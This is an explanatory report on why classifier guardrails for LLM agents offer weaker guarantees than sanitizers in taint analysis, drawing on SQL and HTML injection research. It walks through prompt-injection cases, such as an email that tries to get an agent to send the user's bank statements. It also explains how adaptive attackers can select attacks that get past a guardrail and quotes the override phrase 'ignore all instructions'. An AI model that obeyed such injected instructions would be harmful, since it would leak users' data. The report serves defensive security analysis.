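# Why classifier guardrails behave differently from sanitizers under adaptive attack

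## What do taint analysis, sanitizers and guardrails do?

Taint analysis is a security technique for following untrusted data through a program. A tool attaches a label, called a taint, to outside data that an attacker may control, extends the label to any other data it influences, and raises an alarm if labeled data reaches an operation where it could do harm. Programmers use it to find flaws such as SQL injection, where text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. Almost every useful program has to use outside data, so the tool also needs a rule for removing the label. Usually, it removes the label once the data has passed through a sanitizer, a function that makes the data safe for the operation that will use it.

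The same problem arises for agents built on large language models, which read web pages, files and emails written by strangers and then act on them. Many developers protect these agents with guardrails, which are classifiers that score text and block whatever scores too high. Developers can easily use a guardrail in place of a sanitizer and treat any text it lets through as clean. Whether that is a good idea depends on distinctions between these terms that everyday usage tends to blur.

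### From source to sink

*All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) splits a taint policy into three parts: how taint enters a program, how it spreads as instructions run, and where the program checks for it. Sources are the places where untrusted data enters. A network connection is normally a source, but a configuration file that the operator trusts may not be. Sinks are the operations where untrusted data could do harm, such as a database query or a function that sends a page to a browser.

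Taint has to propagate between the two. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives an example in which *x* is untrusted and the program computes *y = x + 1*, so *y* is tainted too, even though its value is different. An analysis that followed only unchanged values would miss *y*. When an operation combines two values, the result is typically tainted if either of them was.

Schwartz and colleagues illustrate taint analysis with a three-line program. Each value carries a taint status, and the policy forbids the program from jumping to an address that came from input, because an attacker who chooses that address can take over the program.

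| Statement | Result if the user enters 20 | Tainted? |
|---|---|---|
| x := 2 × input | x = 40 | yes |
| y := 5 + x | y = 45 | yes |
| jump to instruction y | the program halts | the check fails |

This is dynamic taint analysis, which tracks data as a program runs. Static tools track data similarly in the source code and report any path from a source to a sink.

Taint analysis can overtaint, labeling a value that does not come from a source, which leads to false alarms. It can also undertaint, losing a real flow and missing an attack. Branches are a common cause of undertainting. If a program sets *y* to 1 only when the input equals 1, the input influences *y* without any part of it being copied into *y*. Schwartz and colleagues explain that an analysis that sees one execution at a time cannot in general detect this influence.

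Under these rules taint only spreads. The labels cover more and more of the program and become less useful to the analyst, so a policy needs some way to clear them. Schwartz and colleagues call the question of when to do so the "taint sanitization problem". The question is easy when an attacker has little or no control over the result. For example, programs often combine a value with itself by exclusive-or to get zero, and the result is zero for any input. *Mystra* (2026), which describes a language for writing taint rules for JavaScript, has a rule that clears taint from the result of *startsWith*, a function that tests how a string begins, because the result is only true or false and contains none of the string. It is harder when the attacker's data continues towards the sink and the program has to handle it before it gets there.

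### Changing the data or judging it

A programmer who finds bad input has two options, according to Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues (2008), in *Saner*, a study of faulty sanitization in web applications. The program can stop and return an error, or it can transform the input into something that is no longer dangerous. They reserve the word sanitization for the transformation. (Memory-error detectors such as LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, which finds bugs like reads past the end of an array, share the name and are a different thing.)

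Their standard example is *htmlentities*, a function in the programming language PHP. It replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page with codes that a browser displays as ordinary text. If someone submits a script, the next visitor's browser will display the script's text but not run it. The program does not need to detect whether the person who submitted the script was an attacker.

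A sanitizer makes input safe for only one kind of sink. Balzarotti and colleagues point out that database commands are harmless to the application inside a web page but can harm it inside a database query. A static analysis tool therefore needs a list of the operations that count as proper sanitization for each type of sink.

A validator, by contrast, checks the data, returns yes or no, and on a yes lets the data through unchanged. Schwartz and colleagues mention a program that uses a number from the user to look something up in a table. If the program first checks that the number lies within the table, an analysis could reasonably treat the result of the lookup as untainted, even though the check has not changed the number.

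Both devices now have precise names in CodeQL, the analysis engine behind GitHub's code scanning. In April 2026, GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* announced that users could declare their own with a short entry in a data file instead of writing custom analysis code. A "barrier" is a function whose output counts as sanitized for a specific type of vulnerability. A "barrier guard" is a function that returns true or false to indicate whether data is safe, and it stops taint in the branch that runs when the result is "safe".

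GitHub's *Customizing library models for C and C++* gives examples of a barrier and a barrier guard. The barrier, *mysql_real_escape_string*, reads the user's text and writes a second string with the special characters escaped. The program builds its query from the second string, which is clean, while the original stays tainted. The barrier guard, a function called *is_safe*, only checks the text. If the text passes, the analysis no longer treats it as tainted, but the text goes into the database unchanged.

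Each entry also names a kind of vulnerability, "sql-injection" in both examples, so neither function clears taint for any other kind of sink. The entry for *is_safe* records the function's name, which argument it examines, which return value counts as acceptance and where the entry came from, but not what the function tests. CodeQL stops tracking the data because whoever wrote the entry vouched for the function.

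Endorsement is the step at which a system stops treating a piece of data as untrusted. A barrier transforms the data, and the system endorses the output. For some transformations, researchers can prove that the output is always safe. A barrier guard only runs a yes-or-no check, and if the attacker's text passes, the system endorses it unchanged.

### Agents and their guardrails

In this report, an agent is a language model with access to tools, meaning functions that search the web, open files, send messages or spend money. The model reads the user's request, decides which tool to call and with what arguments, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. The user's instructions and the tool results both reach the model as text.

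OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes prompt injection as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model by placing malicious instructions in what it reads, and compares it to phishing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injections from jailbreaks by whose intent the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's developer, usually to obtain harmful content, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, perhaps to steal files or send emails in the user's name.

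Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a commercial guardrail that screens the prompts going into a model and the responses coming out. For each type of violation, it estimates how likely the text is to be one, and the customer chooses the level at which it acts. At the "High" setting, the filter flags only near-certain violations and rarely flags harmless text. At "Low and above", it flags text with even a slight sign of a violation, and Google Cloud warns that this setting has a high risk of blocking harmless material.

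That choice affects both the miss rate, which is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that it blocks. For a given classifier, moving the threshold to lower one generally raises the other. For injections and jailbreaks, Google Cloud advises starting at "High" or "Medium and above" to keep false positives down, which means accepting more misses.

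Developers can also put guardrails around individual tools. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check that uses a language model to compare what the agent is doing with what the user asked for. For example, if the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries both to fetch the forecast and to wire money to an unknown recipient, the check flags the transfer because it is unrelated to the weather. The sample configuration sets the model's confidence threshold at 0.7. OpenAI's software for building guarded agents runs this check before and after each tool call, and runs other guardrails, such as the one for jailbreaks, where text enters and leaves the agent as a whole. By default, a violation blocks the tool call and the agent continues.

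The vocabulary around these products can be confusing. Programmers screen a prompt with Model Armor by calling a method named *sanitizeUserPrompt*. For injections and jailbreaks, though, the sample responses in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* consist of a verdict, match or no match, sometimes with a confidence level. Google Cloud's *SanitizeUserPrompt policy*, which covers the same step inside the company's gateway for web services, exposes the result as a true-or-false variable called *promptInjectionDetected*, and a prompt that fails the screening produces an error. In the terms of Balzarotti and colleagues, this is stopping the input, although the name suggests transforming it. One part of Model Armor, its filter for sensitive data, does fit the name because it can remove or replace things like card numbers and pass on the rest.

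### An email from a stranger

OpenAI gives an example of prompt injection in which a user asks an agent to deal with the emails that came in overnight. The agent can read the mailbox and send messages. One email, from a stranger, contains text meant to get the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the stranger.

The source is the tool that returns the text of the email. The sink is the tool that sends a message, including its recipient, body and attachments. The model sits between them, reading the email and writing the arguments for the send tool. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes a design, not yet tested, that applies the classic rule directly to such a system. Under this design, tool responses are untrusted unless the tool is known to be safe, and arguments that trace back to an untrusted response violate the rule if they reach a tool call without passing through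 an explicit sanitizer.

Applied strictly, that rule stops the theft. It also stops the agent from answering its mail. Even an innocent reply takes its recipient's address from the email, and its wording depends on what the sender wrote, so under the "or" rule both are tainted. If the agent is to be of any use, something has to clear the taint, and the guardrail is the obvious candidate. Suppose the developer puts one between the mailbox and the model. Below is GitHub's barrier guard, slightly shortened, and under it the guarded agent in the same notation, with an illustrative threshold:

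```
if (is_safe(user_input))  { mysql_query(user_input); }
if (score(email) < 0.7)   { agent_read(email); }
```

The two lines have the same form, so a guardrail of this sort is a validator. It computes a number where *is_safe* may do something simpler, but the threshold turns that number into a yes or a no, and on a yes the model receives the stranger's email word for word. Having the guardrail check the outgoing message instead would change what it judges but not the form.

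Being a validator does not disqualify a classifier guardrail as a sanitizer, since the range check on the table is also a validator. What must be true of a yes-or-no check before a system may clear taint based on its answer?

For a given sink, let *H* be the set of inputs that would do harm there. A sanitizer *f* justifies clearing the taint if *f(x)* is outside *H* for every input *x*. A validator *v* justifies clearing it if every input *x* that *v* accepts is outside *H*. A single miss, where a harmful value gets through to the sink, breaks either condition. False positives don't affect whether the condition holds, so a validator that rejected every input would satisfy it but be useless.

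The range check meets this condition because it tests the same property that makes the lookup safe. With a table of ten entries, *H* is every number that does not point to one of the ten, and the check rejects exactly those numbers. For the guardrail, the condition is that no possible harmful email scores below the threshold. *H* is also much harder to specify. A request for the March bank statement is routine if it comes from the user's accountant and an attack if it comes from the stranger, even if the wording is identical. The harm is in sending something the user would not have wanted to send, and a classifier has to estimate that from the text it receives. Model Armor, for instance, examines each prompt and response separately, without the conversation history.

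### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The condition covers every input because the attacker chooses the input. Much guardrail testing instead uses a static test set, a fixed collection of known attacks gathered before the test. The tester runs the set through the guardrail and counts how many attacks get past. Google Cloud recommends something similar, advising customers to try their filter settings on a representative set of prompts and responses that includes known bad ones. This is a sensible way to tune a threshold and find out how often the filter will annoy people. The resulting miss rate describes only the attacks in the collection, and Nasr and colleagues note that researchers often reuse published prompts, which were effective against some earlier model when they first appeared.

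Nasr and colleagues define adaptive attackers as those who explicitly change their strategy to counter a defence's design and spend considerable resources doing so. A standard automated attack from an earlier paper is not adaptive if nobody has adjusted it to the defence under test.

How much an attacker can learn between attempts depends on access. In the classification that Nasr and colleagues use, the attacker may have the model's complete internals, may be able to send inputs and see the resulting scores, or may see only the final output. The stranger with the email may see even less, perhaps only whether a bank statement arrives. An attack success rate, the share of attack goals that an attacker achieves, therefore means little without the level of access and the number of attempts allowed.

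For the range check, the distinction between the two kinds of test hardly matters. Even if an attacker knows the code and tries numbers indefinitely, the numbers that pass will be harmless. OpenAI says one advantage of its AI monitors is that it can update them rapidly to block new attacks as it discovers them. This helps, but a range check doesn't need such updates, and a new attack may get past a monitor until the update arrives.

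## Why is a sanitizer trusted, and when is that wrong?

Clearing taint from a sanitizer's output is justified if that output is harmless for every possible input. Testing alone can't establish this, because the possible inputs are unlimited. It requires a proof, which needs an exact description of which outputs are harmful. Researchers can write that description for database queries and web pages because SQL and HTML are formal languages with published grammars.

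### Injection as a change in structure

Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, published what they describe as the first formal definition of injection. In their account, an injection succeeds only if the user's input changes the structure that the programmer intended the query or document to have. Their example is a page in an online store that looks up a customer's saved credit cards. The program joins fixed pieces of SQL to two pieces of input, a name and a numeric code for the type of card. If the customer enters John and 2, the database receives this:

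```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
```

The database parses the query into a tree, with the whole query at the root and single names and numbers at the leaves. The text "John" is the entire content of one node, and the number 2 is the entire content of another. If someone instead enters a card type of 2 followed by the word OR and a condition that is always true, the database returns every card number in the table. In the new tree, no single node contains exactly what the user typed, because the 2 is still part of the comparison with *cardtype* but the rest has become a second condition.

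Su and Wassermann turn this difference into a test. A query is an injection attack if it is valid SQL and any piece of user input in it is not the complete content of a single parse-tree node of a permitted kind. The programmer chooses the permitted kinds. In their experiments, Su and Wassermann allowed literals (plain text and numbers), names and arithmetic expressions.

The store's programmer had tried to prevent injection by escaping the input, which meant doubling each single quote, because that is how SQL represents a quote inside a piece of text. This works for the name field. Unescaped, the quote in O'Brian would end the text after the O, and the database would try to parse "Brian" as SQL. After escaping, the query contains *uname='O''Brian'* and the whole name stays inside one node. The same holds for any name that anyone can type, because in standard SQL only an unpaired quote can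 end the text. Escaping doesn't protect the card type, however. Numbers in SQL have no quotes around them, so an attacker can inject code without typing a quote, and escaping leaves that input unchanged.

A parameterised query protects both fields:

```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname=? AND cardtype=?
```

The program supplies the two values separately, and the database treats whatever fills a placeholder as a literal. If someone enters the OR condition as a card type, it becomes one odd value rather than a second condition. As far as injection goes, the set *H* of harmful inputs is now empty for this sink, so a sanitizer has nothing to catch. This works only because the database keeps code separate from data, which a language model doesn't do because it processes both as ordinary text. Even within SQL, placeholders don't suit programs that store and reuse fragments of queries, as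 the bug tracker Bugzilla does with saved search conditions.

The definition covers only one kind of harm. On the store's page, anyone who types John's name gets John's card numbers, even though the query has the structure the programmer intended. Preventing that requires a separate check on who is asking.

### What the proof covers

Su and Wassermann built a tool, SQLCHECK, based on their definition. It puts a marker before and after each piece of user input, and the markers stay in place as the program assembles the query. Before the query reaches the database, SQLCHECK parses it with a modified SQL grammar, in which a pair of markers may surround only one complete element of a permitted kind. If the query parses, the tool removes the markers and sends it on; otherwise, it blocks the query. Su and Wassermann proved that this procedure lets a query through if and only if it is valid SQL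 and not an injection attack under their definition.

They also tested SQLCHECK on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language, it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about three milliseconds per query. Since the theorem already predicted this result, they treat it mainly as evidence that their code had no serious bugs.

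The attacks came from published exploits, and Su and Wassermann acknowledge that none were written to defeat SQLCHECK. The proof compensates for much of this limitation of a static test set, because an adaptive attacker has to find a case where one of the proof's assumptions fails. Su and Wassermann found such a case themselves. The proof assumes that users cannot type the markers, but the program used random four-letter strings as markers, and an attacker could try them all. Their remedy is to have the program escape any markers in the input, which makes the assumption true again.

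*Defining Code-injection Attacks* (Ray and Ligatti, 2012) raises a deeper objection by showing that the definition itself misses some attacks and flags some harmless input. A call to a database function can fill a single node, so SQLCHECK may accept it even though the attacker has made the database run that function. SQLCHECK can also block a harmless query. For example, a program might join a user's file name and extension with a dot to form one string. Neither input fills a node, so SQLCHECK blocks the query, although the user has injected no code. Programmers can forbid function calls in SQLCHECK's settings, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that programmers would know exactly which kinds of node to forbid.

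Their replacement definition allows a user's characters to form only part of a value, meaning data such as a number or a piece of text, with nothing left to compute. A tool that tracks taint for each character can enforce this while the program runs, in time proportional to the length of the query. They also prove, for a simplified SQL, that any program that always copies some input unchanged into its query is open to attack.

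So a proof of safety is only as reliable as the definition of harm it uses, and in this case experts got the definition wrong for several years. But other researchers could demonstrate the error with short examples and correct it with another exact definition. Parameterised queries are safe under both definitions because a placeholder can only hold a value.

### Checking a sanitizer by machine

Most programs use ordinary sanitizing functions, and someone has to show that they work. *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* (Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues, 2011) introduces BEK, a small programming language for writing sanitizers that a computer can analyse completely. BEK translates each sanitizer into a symbolic finite transducer.

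A finite transducer is a machine with a fixed number of states. For each character it reads, it writes zero or more characters and moves to its next state. An HTML encoder like *htmlentities* needs only one state. It replaces "<" with "&amp;lt;" and copies letters unchanged. A symbolic finite transducer has rules that use conditions, such as "any letter from a to z", while an ordinary one lists every character. For 16-bit Unicode, listing them could multiply the number of rules by 65,536.

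BEK can combine two transducers into one that applies both in sequence, and it can decide whether two transducers give the same output on every input. No algorithm can decide this for two arbitrary programs, so BEK restricts what a sanitizer may do. Together, the two operations allow three checks.

| Property | Meaning | Result | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | Running the sanitizer twice gives the same result as running it once | 19 of 24 programs (about 79.1%) | A second pass corrupts the text or undoes the protection |
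| Commutativity | Two sanitizers give the same result in either order | 12 of 42 comparisons between HTML encoders (28.6%) | One order is safe and the other is not |
| Equivalence | Two sanitizers give the same result on every input | Four of seven HTML encoders match; the other three differ from those four and from each other | Switching to another library opens a hole |

These are practical concerns. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers found that a large web application often applied a sanitizer twice and that the order of sanitizers varied.

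However, 17 of the 19 idempotent programs were routines from a single product, the script filter in Internet Explorer 8, and only two of the other seven programs passed. The seven HTML encoders, which Hooimeijer and colleagues tested separately, all failed because each turns "&amp;" into "&amp;amp;", which contains another "&amp;" for the next pass to encode. The 28.6% is even less impressive, because no two encoders that behaved differently commuted. All 12 successes came from comparing the four equivalent encoders with one another, and two equivalent functions give the same result in either order.

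Checking the three properties can establish whether a sanitizer that is safe on its own stays safe when a programmer repeats, reorders or replaces it. It can't establish that the sanitizer is safe to begin with, because a function that returned its input unchanged would also be idempotent and commute with every other function.

BEK's fourth check tests safety more directly than the others. Given a dangerous string, it works backwards to determine whether any input could make the sanitizer produce it. Hooimeijer and colleagues took 28 examples from a public collection of strings that make browsers run scripts, adapted some and added a few of their own. For text in the body of a page, the check showed that none of the seven encoders could produce any of the strings. For text inside an attribute, such as the address in a link, it ruled out all the strings for one encoder and 93.5% for the other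 six. The set of strings is fixed, but the result for each string covers every possible input to the encoder.

### How real sanitizers fail

Balzarotti and colleagues built their tool, Saner, because most existing analysis tools assumed that a recognised sanitizer worked. Those tools usually reported an error for every sanitizer that programmers had written themselves. Balzarotti and colleagues think this was dangerous too, because programmers came to expect the warnings and had little reason to recheck their code.

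The researchers tested Saner on five PHP applications containing 2,188 sinks, 139 of which received data that had been sanitized in some way. Saner's static analysis cleared 73 of the 139. For the other 66, the tool extracted the sanitizing code and ran it on a large set of attack strings, and at 14 sinks an attack got through. The researchers confirmed all 14 with working exploits, 13 of them for previously unreported vulnerabilities, and checked by hand that the other 52 were harmless. Sanitization therefore failed at about one in ten of the sinks that used it, but the researchers had picked applications with homemade sanitizers, so the figure doesn't describe web software in general.

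A much larger study, *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* (Klein, Barber and colleagues, 2022), reached a similar number. It searched the 20,000 most popular websites for sanitizers that developers had written in JavaScript, the language that runs in the browser. It found 705, of which 12.5% were insecure, and its software automatically produced a working exploit for about half of the insecure ones.

Some of the failures are simple programming mistakes. One application in the Saner study was meant to allow dashes in web addresses, but in the notation its programmer used, a dash between two characters means "everything from the first to the second", and that range included the angle brackets that HTML tags need. Another program had a list of the page events that can trigger a script, but the list was missing one. A third deleted a forbidden word wherever it appeared, but deleting a word can join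 the text on either side into the same word. A second pass would then find something new to delete, which means the sanitizer is not idempotent.

Validators have the same problem. In *Sound and Precise Analysis of Web Applications for Injection Vulnerabilities*, Wassermann and Su (2007) found a news program that was meant to accept only numeric user IDs. Its check looked for a digit anywhere in the text, so it would accept any SQL command that contained a digit. The check was missing the two characters that tie the pattern to the start and end of the text, which the program does use elsewhere.

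Other failures occur when a sanitizer works as designed but is used in the wrong context, as with escaping quotes in the card type field. Klein and colleagues give another example, JavaScript's built-in function *encodeURI*, which encodes double quotes but not single quotes, so it is safe in a double-quoted attribute but unsafe in a single-quoted one. Most of the sanitizers they found would fail if a developer moved them to a slightly different place.

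A label that is either on or off cannot catch this, as Wassermann and Su point out. Once the escaping function has cleared the taint, the tool has no record of whether the text is going into a quoted field or a numeric one. Labels for each type of vulnerability, like those in CodeQL, don't distinguish the two fields either, because both come under "sql-injection". Wassermann and Su's tool instead works out a grammar for all the queries a program could send and checks where user input can appear in them. It returns either a list of bugs or the word "verified". On five PHP applications, it found 19 real vulnerabilities that users could exploit directly and raised five false alarms. It reported nothing in one application of 23,000 lines.

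When text passes through two languages before reaching the user, the order in which sanitizers are applied matters. Google's CTemplate framework has one function that makes text safe inside JavaScript and another that makes it safe inside HTML. According to Hooimeijer and colleagues, applying the JavaScript function first allows some attacks that the opposite order prevents. Each function works correctly on its own, so a tool that only checks whether both were applied would not detect the wrong order.

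### When the browser reads the page differently

Sanitizing is hardest when some HTML has to be allowed, such as bold text and links in comments. Encoding every special character would be safe, but it would destroy the formatting. Instead, these sanitizers parse the comment into a tree, delete the forbidden elements, and write the tree back out as text. The reader's browser then parses that text again. If the browser interprets the markup differently than the sanitizer did, something the sanitizer treated as harmless text can run as a script.

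Sanitizers and browsers often disagree about how to parse HTML because browsers repair broken HTML using long, strange rules. Balzarotti and colleagues had already found a simple case in a guestbook that removed scripts only if they had a closing tag, even though browsers supply a missing one. Klein and Johns (2024) searched for such cases systematically in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*. They wrote a program to generate HTML that is difficult to parse and fed its output to 11 sanitizers and the major browsers. Every sanitizer parsed some input incorrectly, and the researchers could automatically bypass all but two. The sanitizers scored from 0.15 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 means that a sanitizer's tree always matches Chrome's.

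Klein and Johns conclude that a sanitizer running on a server cannot be secure and also leave all harmless content intact, because it doesn't know which browser will read its output. This limits the case for trusting sanitizers, which depends on knowing the grammar that the visitor's browser will apply.

Even plain escaping can fail at this level. In February 2025, the developers of the PostgreSQL database fixed four of its escaping functions, which had failed to neutralise quotes in text that was not valid in its character encoding (PostgreSQL, *CVE-2025-1094*, 2025). A program was at risk if it used the escaped text to build input for *psql*, the database's interactive terminal. A taint analysis that listed those functions as trusted sanitizers would have treated their output as clean.

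### Finding and fixing the fault

Sanitizers fail fairly often, and the trust that analysis tools place in them is sometimes wrong. They differ from classifier guardrails in how their failures are resolved. For example, BEK took less than a second to establish that an HTML encoder in Microsoft's .NET software left single quotes unencoded, while the one in the company's AntiXSS library encoded them. The fault is in a single function, and the single quote is the counterexample. A programmer can fix it by adding one rule, then run the comparison again and get an answer that covers every input.

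Most of the other failures can also be traced to specific faults that developers can fix. PostgreSQL named the four functions and released corrected versions for five branches on one day. Klein and Johns list 16 bypasses in maintained sanitizers, each with its cause, and note that encoding text when writing the tree back out would have stopped all but two. By publication, six of the 16 were fixed, another six had entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the remaining four had at least been reported to the developers.

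One of those four shows where the pattern fails. Firefox parsed certain embedded graphics differently from the HTML standard, so a sanitizer that followed the standard was unsafe for Firefox users. The cause was known exactly, but it was unclear who should fix it. If the sanitizer's developers worked around the difference, they would degrade the output for everyone else, and if they didn't, Firefox users would stay at risk. Klein and Johns reported the difference to Mozilla, which had not yet resolved it.

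Repairing a sanitizer that encodes every special character can restore a guarantee. But a sanitizer that tries to recognise the dangerous parts of rich HTML resembles a detector, in that developers repair one bypass at a time and have no proof that none remain.

### The detectors that web security tried

Web developers have also used tools that try to recognise attacks rather than make input safe for a particular sink. A web application firewall, for example, blocks requests that look malicious before they reach the website. Su and Wassermann discuss two early commercial firewalls, AppShield and InterDo, and other filters that match input against patterns. They consider these tools better than nothing, but none can establish anything about the structure of the resulting query.

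On the store's page, the text with the OR condition is an attack in the card type field but harmless in the name field, where it would just be a strange name. A firewall can inspect the request but not the query that the program will build from it. Ray and Ligatti prove more generally that a tool with access only to a program's inputs and outputs must miss some injections or raise some false alarms. It can be set to err on the side of blocking, but a filter that bans single quotes also rejects the name O'Brian.

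Browser makers also tried detection, but later gave it up. They wanted to stop cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in someone else's web page. In one common form, the attacker puts the script into a link, and a vulnerable website copies it into the page it sends back. Microsoft added a filter for this to Internet Explorer 8 in 2008, and Google added one called XSS Auditor to Chrome in 2010. Both filters compared the browser's request with the returned page. If the same script appeared in each, the browser disabled the script or refused to load the page.

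*Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010) found that the best existing browser XSS filters were either too slow or easy to bypass, and proposed a better design. In *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (text/plain, 2018), Eric Lawrence of Microsoft rates Chrome's filter as faster and more accurate than Microsoft's because it examined the page after parsing, but he still considers the approach limited. Attackers could adjust an attack until it passed the filter before releasing it, and the bypass kept working until the next browser release, which took six weeks for Chrome and months for Internet Explorer. Browser makers also had to keep the filters lenient to avoid blocking innocent pages.

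Google's own figures were worse. *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities* (Security Boulevard, 2019) quotes Eduardo Vela Nava, a Google security engineer, as saying that his team looked at every internal scripting bug that triggered XSS Auditor over three months and found a way past the filter for each one. He also said they had no evidence that it stopped any attacks. Google's experts are not typical attackers, and the filter may have stopped some cruder attempts that nobody counted. But the survey shows that Google could infer very little from the filter's alarms about whether a determined attacker would fail.

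Detection also left the browser with a problem that a sanitizer doesn't have. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Google's proposal to drop the feature, Sepez (2019) wrote, "Once detected, there's nothing good to do." If the browser disabled the suspicious part of a page, attackers could use the filter to alter pages that had been safe, and Internet Explorer's filter made some pages that contained no script run one. BEK had correctly found that filter's routines to be idempotent, but this didn't help, because the mistake was changing those pages at all. If the browser blocked the page instead, an attacker could guess some text and learn from the blocking whether it appeared in a page that the attacker had no right to read. Lawrence notes that even an ideal filter would leak this information, because it cannot determine whether the text came from the request or was already in the page.

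Microsoft removed the filter from its Edge browser in October 2018. A programming error had made it run on the wrong pages, and the many bug reports that followed led the team to reconsider its value. Google disabled XSS Auditor in August 2019 and removed it in Chrome 78, according to The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*. Apple's browser engine, WebKit, kept its version until Fulgham (2021) announced in *Intent to Remove* that the maintenance burden far outweighed a "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit". Firefox never shipped one. Lawrence advises websites to rely on server software designed to prevent injection and on measures such as Content Security Policy, which lets a site specify which scripts the browser may run.

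Braun's *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack* reports that Chrome's security team did not treat XSS Auditor bypasses as security bugs because they had become so numerous. A comparable flaw in an escaping function gets an entry in the vulnerability catalogue and a new release. The filter also reduced the pressure to fix vulnerable pages. Vela Nava said Google struggled to explain to developers why they should repair a page when the browser had told them it had stopped the attack.

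## What guarantee can a classifier give?

The proof for an HTML encoder covers every possible input string, so it holds no matter who writes the input. The evidence for a guardrail is usually the share of attacks it caught from some collection. Writing the two claims in symbols shows how much they differ.

### Every input or the average input

With *H* again standing for the harmful inputs, a sanitizer *f* comes with this claim:

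```
For every input x:  f(x) is not in H.
```

A guardrail gives each text a score *s(x)* and lets through anything below a threshold *t*. To measure it, a tester draws attacks from some distribution *D*, such as a published collection, and reports the miss rate *m*:

```
For x drawn at random from the attacks in D:  Pr[ s(x) < t ] = m.
```

Unlike the sanitizer's claim, the guardrail's claim depends entirely on *D*, and an attacker doesn't draw from *D* at random. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 known attacks and the guardrail blocks 990, for a miss rate of 1%. An attacker with the same collection and a copy of the guardrail can repeat the test, keep the ten attacks that passed, and send only those. The miss rate for this attacker is 100%, even though 1% was correct for attacks picked at random from the collection.

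If even one harmful text scores below the threshold and the attacker can find it, *m* puts no limit on the attacker's success. This is true even if the guardrail blocks all 1,000 attacks in a test, because the tester can then conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks from the same distribution.

A low miss rate is still useful because it stops people who copy old attacks without checking them, and it may make a working attack harder to find. But *m* doesn't measure how much harder, because the ten misses could be ten flukes or ten versions of one simple trick that anyone would try next.

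The false positive rate is also an average, but a more dependable one. People writing ordinary emails don't choose their words to set off a filter, so next month's mail will probably resemble last month's. The false negative rate depends on what an attacker chooses to send.

### The same words from two senders

So far *H* has been a set of texts, but for an agent, harm depends on both the text *x* and its circumstances *c*: who sent it, what the user asked for, and whether its claims are true. If the user's accountant and a stranger send the same request for a bank statement, a classifier that sees only *x* gives both requests the same score. At any threshold, it therefore either blocks the accountant's request or allows the stranger's.

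Malware has the same problem. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker the owner installed on purpose, or a trade-off the owner knowingly accepted.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested this on 4,200 pairs of business emails written by a language model. The emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one pair, a colleague sends a draft supplier agreement. In the first version, the colleague adds that company policy has already authorised the user's assistant to send acknowledgments. In the second, the colleague adds that an automated reply would be fine. Only in the first does the colleague claim a permission that the user never gave.

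The researchers ran two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, on all 8,400 emails. They measured how often each version scored a random email with a false claim above a random neutral one, where 0.5 is chance, and got 0.43 and 0.59. This was a hard test because the emails deliberately avoided phrases such as "ignore all instructions" that Prompt Guard learned to detect. The scores therefore don't measure its performance on cruder attacks, but an attacker can avoid those phrases too.

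Whether the assistant should reply also depended on what the user had asked for. Some users had asked only for a summary of their mail, and others had asked the assistant to confirm receipt. Prompt Guard's input did not include these requests. A guardrail that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, like the OpenAI check described earlier, has more information for judging whether a reply is appropriate.

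Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act if the statement is true and refuse if it is false. They prove that when a legitimate request and an attack look identical to the agent, its error rates on the two add up to 1, however capable it is. If the agent acts with probability *p* on what it sees, it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*.

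The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies only where such a pair exists, and the paper acknowledges that this depends on what the agent can verify. If the agent can look up the approval in a trusted record, the two situations no longer look the same. The remedy is then evidence from outside the email, which training on the wording of emails cannot supply.

Developers of these systems have reached similar views. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that input filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. *PIShield* (2025) acknowledges that its detector, which reads a model's internal activity, may flag harmless instructions that belong in a document, and that the line between harmless and malicious instructions is often ambiguous.

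### Do models separate instructions from data?

A missed injection would matter less if the model never followed instructions in emails. Parameterised queries stop databases from treating data as instructions, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that language models can have an equivalent protection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that the familiar comparison between the two is dangerous.

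The argument is that a database engine processes instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides an order in a CV, nothing inherent in the model marks that sentence as data. Detecting attacks, training the model to prefer its real instructions and labelling the data are all attempts to add a distinction the technology lacks. Developers may therefore never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection in the way they can SQL injection.

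David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who has fewer. The NCSC advises developers to assume that the trick will sometimes work and to limit the damage with ordinary code, for instance by denying a model powerful tools while it reads strangers' emails. It also warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

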